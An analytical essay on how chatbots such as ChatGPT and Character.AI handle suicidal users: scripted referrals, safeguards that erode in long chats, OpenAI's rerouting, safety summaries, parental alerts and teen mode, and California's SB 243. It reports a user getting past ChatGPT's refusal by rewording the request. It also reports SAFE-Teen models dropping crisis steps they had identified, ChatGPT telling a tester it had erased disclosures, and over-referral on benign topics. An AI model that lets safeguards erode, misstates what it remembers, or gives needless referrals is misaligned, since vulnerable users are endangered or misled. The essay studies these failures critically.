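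Therapists see a similar reaction. A professional interviewed by Tang, Qian and colleagues said that when she has to escalate a client's suicidal intent, some clients feel betrayed and say they won't tell her anything again. She can try to repair the relationship over the following sessions. A chatbot that repeats its script doesn't repair it, and the user can leave. One participant switched to Gemini after ChatGPT refused her. A user who switches during a crisis starts over with a chatbot that has no record of what they disclosed.

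According to his parents' complaint, Adam Raine got past ChatGPT's refusal on 21 March 2025 with a single harmless excuse. When a safeguard refuses a question but allows a reworded version, people mainly learn to reword their questions.

A developer who tries to keep users from feeling rejected can end up with a chatbot that leaves out referrals they need. In SAFE-Teen, some models planned to omit crisis resources after the simulated teenager had turned down help, when a person may need them more than before. Continuing the conversation also creates more chances for an unsafe reply.

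A warmer manner may also make a referral hurt more. Tang, Qian and colleagues argue that users experienced a refusal as a break in a relationship that the rest of the product had encouraged. The more a chatbot presents itself as a friend, the more its helpline message sounds like a friend leaving, and the stronger the pressure on a developer to soften the message. A chatbot that had been clear about its limits from the start could probably send the same message and do less harm.

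### The case for referrals

Scripted referrals have advantages over more personal replies. A company can have experts write the text once and show it millions of times at almost no cost. A fixed text also avoids two risks of the chatbot's own replies, which can vary by chance and drift into agreement with a despairing user. These risks are a good argument for triggering the referral from outside the model.

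A referral can also help many people even if only a small share act on it. In October 2025, when ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, OpenAI's estimate implied that about 1.2 million showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. If one in a hundred contacted a helpline as a result, that would be 12,000 people a week. The real rate is unknown, but research cited by Ajmani and colleagues indicates that 988 reduces the immediate risk for people who call. A message that irritates most users without helping them could still be worth showing if it prompts a small share to seek help, provided it doesn't lead others to hide their distress.

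A chatbot also can't assess risk as a clinician can. One of the professionals said she asks about a plan, the intent to act on it, access to the means and any earlier attempts, and her concern depends on the answers. A chatbot can ask the same questions, but it has only the typed answers and can't see the person, contact their family or follow up the next day if they stop replying. The professionals acknowledged that a bare phone number can feel as though the AI is "hanging up", but most still supported referring people to human care. One reasoned that any reply might be misread, so deferring to a professional was the safest default.

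Both groups wanted referrals that fit the person better. One professional suggested asking which of two crisis services the user would be more likely to use, because making a choice can help someone act. Ajmani and colleagues propose that the chatbot help the user name one person to contact and work out what to say, while keeping immediate escalation for emergencies. Their proposal resembles the approach that did better in the 2019 trial, though nobody appears to have tested it with suicidal chatbot users. It also requires the model to generate several replies to someone in distress, when it is more likely to make mistakes.

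AirGee, a 44-year-old American in Siddals and colleagues' study, did not feel rejected when Pi encouraged her to talk to her therapist. Pi did this when their conversations got too dark, but it kept talking to her, and she already had a therapist.

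## What has been done to make safeguards hold

A week after the Raines sued, OpenAI announced that it would soon route some sensitive conversations to a different kind of model. Over the next year it began alerting parents and friends, keeping notes of warning signs from one chat to the next, and running a special mode for teenagers. Character.AI stopped letting teenagers chat freely with its characters. Most of these changes address either chatbots' drift into compliance or referrals that feel like rejection, and some could reduce one problem while worsening the other.

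### Rerouting to reasoning models

OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) describes a router, software that picks a model to suit the conversation. If a conversation showed signs of acute distress, the router would send it to a reasoning model such as GPT-5-thinking, whichever model the user had chosen. Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they reply. OpenAI trains its own with deliberative alignment, which teaches them the company's safety rules and has them reason about those rules before answering. The company said its tests showed that these models follow the rules more consistently and are harder to manipulate.

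Rerouting mainly addresses drift into compliance. A model that goes back over the conversation before replying is more likely to connect a harmless-sounding question with an earlier disclosure. But the announcement gave no results for long conversations with someone in crisis, and OpenAI's later claim of over 95% reliability in long conversations doesn't separate the effect of routing from that of a better model. Reasoning can also fail in the same way as an ordinary reply. In SAFE-Teen, some models identified a risk in their reasoning, then dropped a protective step because the teenager had already refused help.

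The router also has to detect the distress. Suppose the ordinary model gives an unsafe reply to 5% of a suicidal user's messages and the reasoning model to 1%. If the router catches 90% of those messages, the overall rate falls to 1.4%. If it catches only 30%, which might happen when the user hints at suicide without naming it, the rate is still 3.8%. Rerouting therefore helps most with explicit statements, which chatbots already handle best. The reasoning model also receives the earlier replies, including any bad ones, and Anthropic's tests suggest that even a better model can have trouble recovering from those.

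Users can feel rejected when the chatbot's tone changes suddenly just after they disclose something, as the complaints in September 2025 showed. A reasoning model might write a more thoughtful referral than the ordinary model, but OpenAI has not published a comparison.

### Safety summaries

Rerouting does not help when the model no longer has access to a user's earlier disclosure. On 14 May 2026, OpenAI described safety summaries, which are short factual notes on earlier statements by a user that are relevant to a serious risk of suicide, self-harm or harm to others. A model trained for safety reasoning writes them, and OpenAI says they are not meant for personalisation or as a general long-term memory.

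Suppose a user tells ChatGPT on Monday that she wants to die, then opens a new chat on Thursday and asks something that would be ordinary from anyone else. Without a summary of Monday's chat, the new one may contain nothing that gives ChatGPT a reason to be careful. OpenAI says it uses these summaries only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. It has trained ChatGPT to respond to them by calming the situation, withholding dangerous details or steering the user towards something safer.

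OpenAI says it keeps the summaries "only for a limited time" but doesn't say how long. Mental health experts advised the company on when to write one and how long the model should take it into account. The retention period matters because a previous attempt is the best predictor of future risk, and the conversations in the Raine case ran for months. In the Habib case, Mathias died 23 days after his direct question, so a summary kept for two weeks would have expired before his death. Keeping summaries for years would cover such cases, but a technology company would then hold a lasting record of a person's worst moments.

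OpenAI reported these gains from its own tests, which it designed to be difficult:

| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Long single conversations | 50% | 16% |
| Across conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% | 52% |

The top row probably provides little evidence about the summaries, because OpenAI presents them as a tool for separate conversations. It says it uses new policies and training to spot risk within a single conversation.

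The bigger gap is that OpenAI published no starting rates. It wrote that "safe-response performance improved by 50%", which could mean several things:

| What "improved by 50%" might mean | Safe replies before | Safe replies after | Still unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The safe share grew by half | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| The safe share grew by half | 60% | 90% | 10% |
| The safe share rose by 50 points | 30% | 80% | 20% |
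| The unsafe share halved | 90% | 95% | 5% |

The most natural reading is that the share of safe replies grew by half. That share can't exceed 100% after the update, so it would have been at most two-thirds before. ChatGPT would then have failed to give the intended reply in at least a third of these conversations until May 2026. By the same reasoning, the earlier failure rate in the test across conversations would have been at least 28%. These are hard cases, so ordinary users would have seen far fewer failures. But the failure rate after the update could be almost anything from zero upwards, so a parent can't tell from the announcement whether the problem is nearly solved.

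OpenAI's August 2026 scores on self-harm conversations with simulated users are the closest figures with a baseline. GPT-5.5 Instant originally scored 83.9%, then 85.2% after a May update and 96.7% after a June update. If either update included the new training, about 3% to 15% of replies in that test were still unsafe afterwards. This is a guess, because the tests differ and may have been run without the summaries.

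OpenAI also scored the summaries in more than 4,000 evaluations. They averaged 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy average could mean that two-thirds of the summaries lost a point for a small error or, if the scale starts at 1, that one in six was badly wrong and the rest were perfect.

A mistaken summary could affect a user's later chats. A novelist whose plot ChatGPT mistook for a confession might get crisis referrals for weeks, and someone who has recovered might find the chatbot still treating them as a patient. OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without the summaries. That finding is reassuring for most people, but it doesn't cover those whose summaries are wrong or outdated.

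Summaries might also make referrals less repetitive if they recorded which kinds of help someone had already tried. In Siddals and colleagues' interviews, Anna described a chatbot that ignored her remark that her crisis line hadn't helped. But OpenAI describes the summaries only as a record of risk.

None of this prevents a model from drifting from its safeguards while the disclosure is still in its context, as some models did in SAFE-Teen.

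### Break reminders

Reminders to take a break aim to shorten chats, so they should reduce both the number of chances for an unsafe reply and any erosion of safeguards within a chat. If each reply has a constant 0.1% chance of being unsafe, stopping after 150 replies instead of 300 cuts the chance of at least one unsafe reply from 26% to 14%. If the risk instead rises steadily from 0.1% to 1% at the 300th reply, stopping halfway cuts that chance from 81% to 39%. Breaks therefore help more when safeguards erode, provided that the user stops and later starts a new chat, because returning to the same chat brings back much the same context window.

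OpenAI's main evidence for the reminders is that nearly half of teenagers' conversations paused or ended within five minutes of one, but there was no comparison group. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens*, an assessment published in autumn 2026, found that the reminders seldom appeared. Testers saw two in nearly 2,000 prompts on teenage accounts, both in chats of more than 150 messages, or about an hour and a half. They saw none in three-hour sessions of close to 400 prompts spread over several chats.

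The reminder seems to depend on the length of a single chat. That makes some sense as a defence against erosion, because the context window starts almost empty in a new chat. But it is a poor defence against the other problems of a long night, such as lost sleep, growing attachment and the number of replies.

Suggesting a break to someone in crisis can sound dismissive, and it might leave them alone when they shouldn't be. A reminder tailored to the conversation could suggest calling a particular person instead. OpenAI hasn't said whether its break reminders change when the user is in distress.

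### Alerts to parents and trusted contacts

An alert to another person still works if the chatbot's replies have gone wrong, as long as a separate classifier detects the danger. Unlike a helpline referral, it also doesn't depend on the user making a call.

OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (29 September 2025) describes controls for teenagers' ChatGPT accounts. A parent and a teenager link their accounts by invitation. The parent can then set quiet hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, turn off its memory or remove voice mode. If OpenAI's systems detect that the teenager may be thinking of self-harm, a small trained team reviews the case. If the team sees signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text and phone notification. The company accepted that some alerts would be false but argued that alerting a parent was better than staying silent. It also admitted that people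 can get around its guardrails if they try.

OpenAI gave no figures on how many alerts it sends, how many are correct or how many cases it misses. Common Sense Media tried to find out what triggers an alert. Its testers created more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent and posed as four teenagers in crisis for between five minutes and an hour. No alert arrived, although every conversation included explicit disclosures about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating.

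OpenAI replied that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, and it has since added this to its help pages. Some test accounts had been linked for less time than that and others for longer, so the delay explains only part of the result. Human reviewers may also have recognised some of the conversations as tests, though nobody outside OpenAI can check this.

Testers did get four alerts on two accounts they had used for weeks. On one, before the teenage mode launched, the alerts came three hours and three days after the first crisis-level disclosure. On the other, tested after the launch, both came within an hour. Neither of the two later alerts showed when the worrying conversation had taken place, and OpenAI didn't repeat either as the conversations continued. Common Sense Media infers that alerts depend more on an account's accumulated history than on how serious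 a single disclosure is.

If that inference is right, the system is good at detecting risk that builds over time, which earlier safeguards did poorly. Adding up signs over time could have identified Adam Raine early, but it would respond too slowly to a teenager who has used ChatGPT for homework for a year and one night says plainly that she wants to die. A sensible design would raise an alert for either a single grave message or many milder ones. Some of the therapy apps that Common Sense Media tested called a parent within 15 minutes of a first explicit disclosure.

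Alerts could also make teenagers hide their distress, especially those afraid of a parent. One of the four invented teenagers had an abusive father, so an alert might endanger her. In another test, on a linked account, ChatGPT told the tester that it would not contact parents. That may be literally true, since OpenAI sends the alerts, but a teenager whose mother then got one would have good reason never to confide in ChatGPT again.

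Few families may use ChatGPT's parental controls. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, written for Common Sense Media, Torney and Radesky point out that most families don't understand or adopt parental controls on social media, and they ask how many ChatGPT accounts are linked to a parent's. A teenager can unlink their account at any time, though OpenAI then tells the parent.

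In May 2026, OpenAI introduced Trusted Contact, which lets adult users choose in advance someone ChatGPT may notify if it detects a serious concern. The contact must be an adult and accept an invitation within a week. When automated monitoring detects such a concern, ChatGPT first tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Reviewers then decide whether to notify the contact, and aim to do so within an hour.

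Telling the user first makes them less likely to feel betrayed. The suggested openings resemble what Ajmani and colleagues proposed. Zane Shamblin's last conversation went on for hours, so a one-hour review might have been quick enough in a case like his. But he would have had to enrol beforehand and name someone, and people who feel they have nobody are the least likely to do that. OpenAI has published no results for the feature.

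### ChatGPT for Teens

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI combined many of these repairs in a mode for anyone who gives an age between 13 and 17 or whom its software estimates to be under 18. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes the mode's stricter content rules, break reminders, study tools and new alerts to parents about eating disorders. Under its rules, ChatGPT should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. If the model follows those rules, a referral should feel less like a friend leaving, and persona drift should be less likely.

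Common Sense Media tested the product with more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch and half after it, and rated it an "Unacceptable Risk" for under-18s. It also reported that ChatGPT did not directly facilitate suicide or self-harm in its tests. Its criticism was mainly that ChatGPT missed chances to get teenagers to help. Child psychiatrists had decided beforehand that 201 of the mental health prompts called for a crisis resource:

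| What the reply did | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gave any hotline, professional or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged talking to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Used urgent language | 88% | 78% |

The fall from 77% to 74% is about six replies out of 201 and could easily be due to chance. The drop in hotline mentions is more likely to be real. For suicide and self-harm, they fell from 88% to 77%, although the share of replies offering any resource stayed at 88%.

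After the launch, ChatGPT left out referrals that mattered. OpenAI may have meant to replace some hotline numbers with advice to tell an adult, which would suit users who feel brushed off by a phone number. But the share of replies containing a question also fell, from virtually all before the launch to only 13% afterwards, and questions would make a conversation feel attentive and help judge the danger. The mode also gave a crisis resource in 27 of 30 replies about attention disorders, where the experts thought none was needed. Teenagers who see unneeded referrals might learn to ignore them.

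In one exchange, a tester weakened a safeguard with little pressure by describing symptoms of psychosis, then saying it had been a joke and asking ChatGPT to forget it. ChatGPT replied that it had removed the disclosures from its memory, though it also recommended speaking to an adult. If safety summaries work as OpenAI describes, ChatGPT might have kept a note of the disclosure, but a teenager or parent could not have told that from the reply.

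Common Sense Media ran the two rounds of tests one after the other, so an unrelated change to the model could explain the differences, and it didn't calculate how often its raters agreed. It also reported its crisis figures by topic rather than by turn, so they can't show whether the new mode works any better late in a conversation.

ChatGPT's teenage mode helps only the teenagers the software identifies. Testers registered several accounts as 19-year-olds, then spent a week sending about 1,000 prompts on topics such as middle school and puberty. ChatGPT acknowledged that one user was 13, but none of the accounts moved into the teenage mode. A week may be too short, since the software also considers how long an account has existed. Still, an explicit statement of age should count heavily, and the chatbot's acknowledgement could lead a parent to assume that the protections were on.

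Common Sense Media wants OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until independent tests show that the safeguards work. OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) had already argued against such a ban, comparing it to keeping an earlier generation off the internet until they were 18. The child safety experts interviewed for Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* varied in their enthusiasm, but all wanted extensive independent testing first. That seems a minimal request, given that OpenAI's own figures lack baselines. OpenAI has begun to add evaluations for under-18s to its system cards, though these use its own tests.

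### Ending open-ended chat on Character.AI

Character.AI ended long conversations for teenagers instead of trying to make such conversations safe. On 29 October 2025 it announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat with characters by 25 November. Until then they could chat for up to two hours a day, and that limit would shrink over the following weeks. One reason the company gave, in a statement quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025), was the question of how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". Karandeep Anand, its chief executive, denied that specific safety concerns had prompted the change. But in an interview with Mashable, which CCStartup reproduced, he referred to OpenAI's admission about long conversations.

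The replacement, Stories, lets teenagers follow an illustrated plot and pick from three options at fixed points, according to TechRadar's *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged*. Users who can't type freely can't wear a safeguard down, so drift into compliance should disappear. But they also can't tell a character that they want to die, so the app has become safer partly by cutting off messages from users in trouble, like those Juliana Peralta sent her character.

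To a teenager already attached to a character, the ban may feel like a larger version of the rejection that a scripted referral can cause. According to SiliconANGLE, about 10% of the app's 20 million users were minors, so around two million people stood to lose access. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) quotes Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families, who called the ban a "good first step". Jain also said the company had not addressed the psychological effect of suddenly cutting off dependent users, or the features that make adults dependent. *Teens are upset that they can't speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore* (Jones) describes anguish among some heavy users. The month of shrinking limits was a reasonable precaution, but Character.AI doesn't appear to have published anything on how those users fared or how many moved to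 other chatbots.

The ban also depends on knowing users' ages, since a 15-year-old who passes as an adult can still have unlimited conversations. Character.AI said it would introduce a system to check ages, and Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) immediately reported questions about that plan.

### What the law requires

California was among the first states to regulate these products. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several interactions. That plausibly includes ChatGPT as well as Character.AI. Operators must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and publish its details. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service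 through a notice. Operators must also tell users they know to be minors that the chatbot is AI, and at least every three hours of continuing interaction, remind them of this and suggest a break.

From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they issued. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. New York has had a similar law since November 2025, and it requires that adults, too, be told every three hours that the chatbot isn't human.

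On paper, the California rules apply to the whole conversation. The referral duty continues after the first disclosure, so an operator whose pop-up appeared at turn 3 but not at turn 200 would arguably be breaking the law. A fixed notice triggered by a classifier could meet that duty in a conversation of any length, because it doesn't depend on the chatbot's replies. But a company could show the notice every time while the chatbot's replies grew steadily worse, as the Raines say happened to their son.

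The duty to prevent harmful content is more relevant to safeguard erosion, since it concerns what the chatbot writes. But the law requires a protocol without setting a standard for how well it must work at any point in a conversation. A company could probably satisfy most of SB 243 with a chatbot that does well in brief exchanges and much worse in long ones, the pattern that Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025) describes.

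The annual reports will include the number of referrals but not the number of failures. OpenAI says ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to sources of help more than 100 times, which would count in the company's favour by that measure. But a high number could also mean that a chatbot was repeating a script to people who had stopped reading it.

The break reminder is the only provision aimed at length, and its three-hour interval is long. By his parents' figures, Adam was using ChatGPT for 3.7 hours a day in March 2025, so he might have seen one reminder a day. He might have seen none if switching chats restarted the clock, which is unclear because the law doesn't define a continuing interaction.

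In late amendments, California lawmakers replaced third-party audits with self-reporting and limited the three-hourly reminders to users the operator knows are minors, according to a legislative analysis. An outside auditor could have run the same crisis conversation for 10 turns and for 300 and compared the replies.
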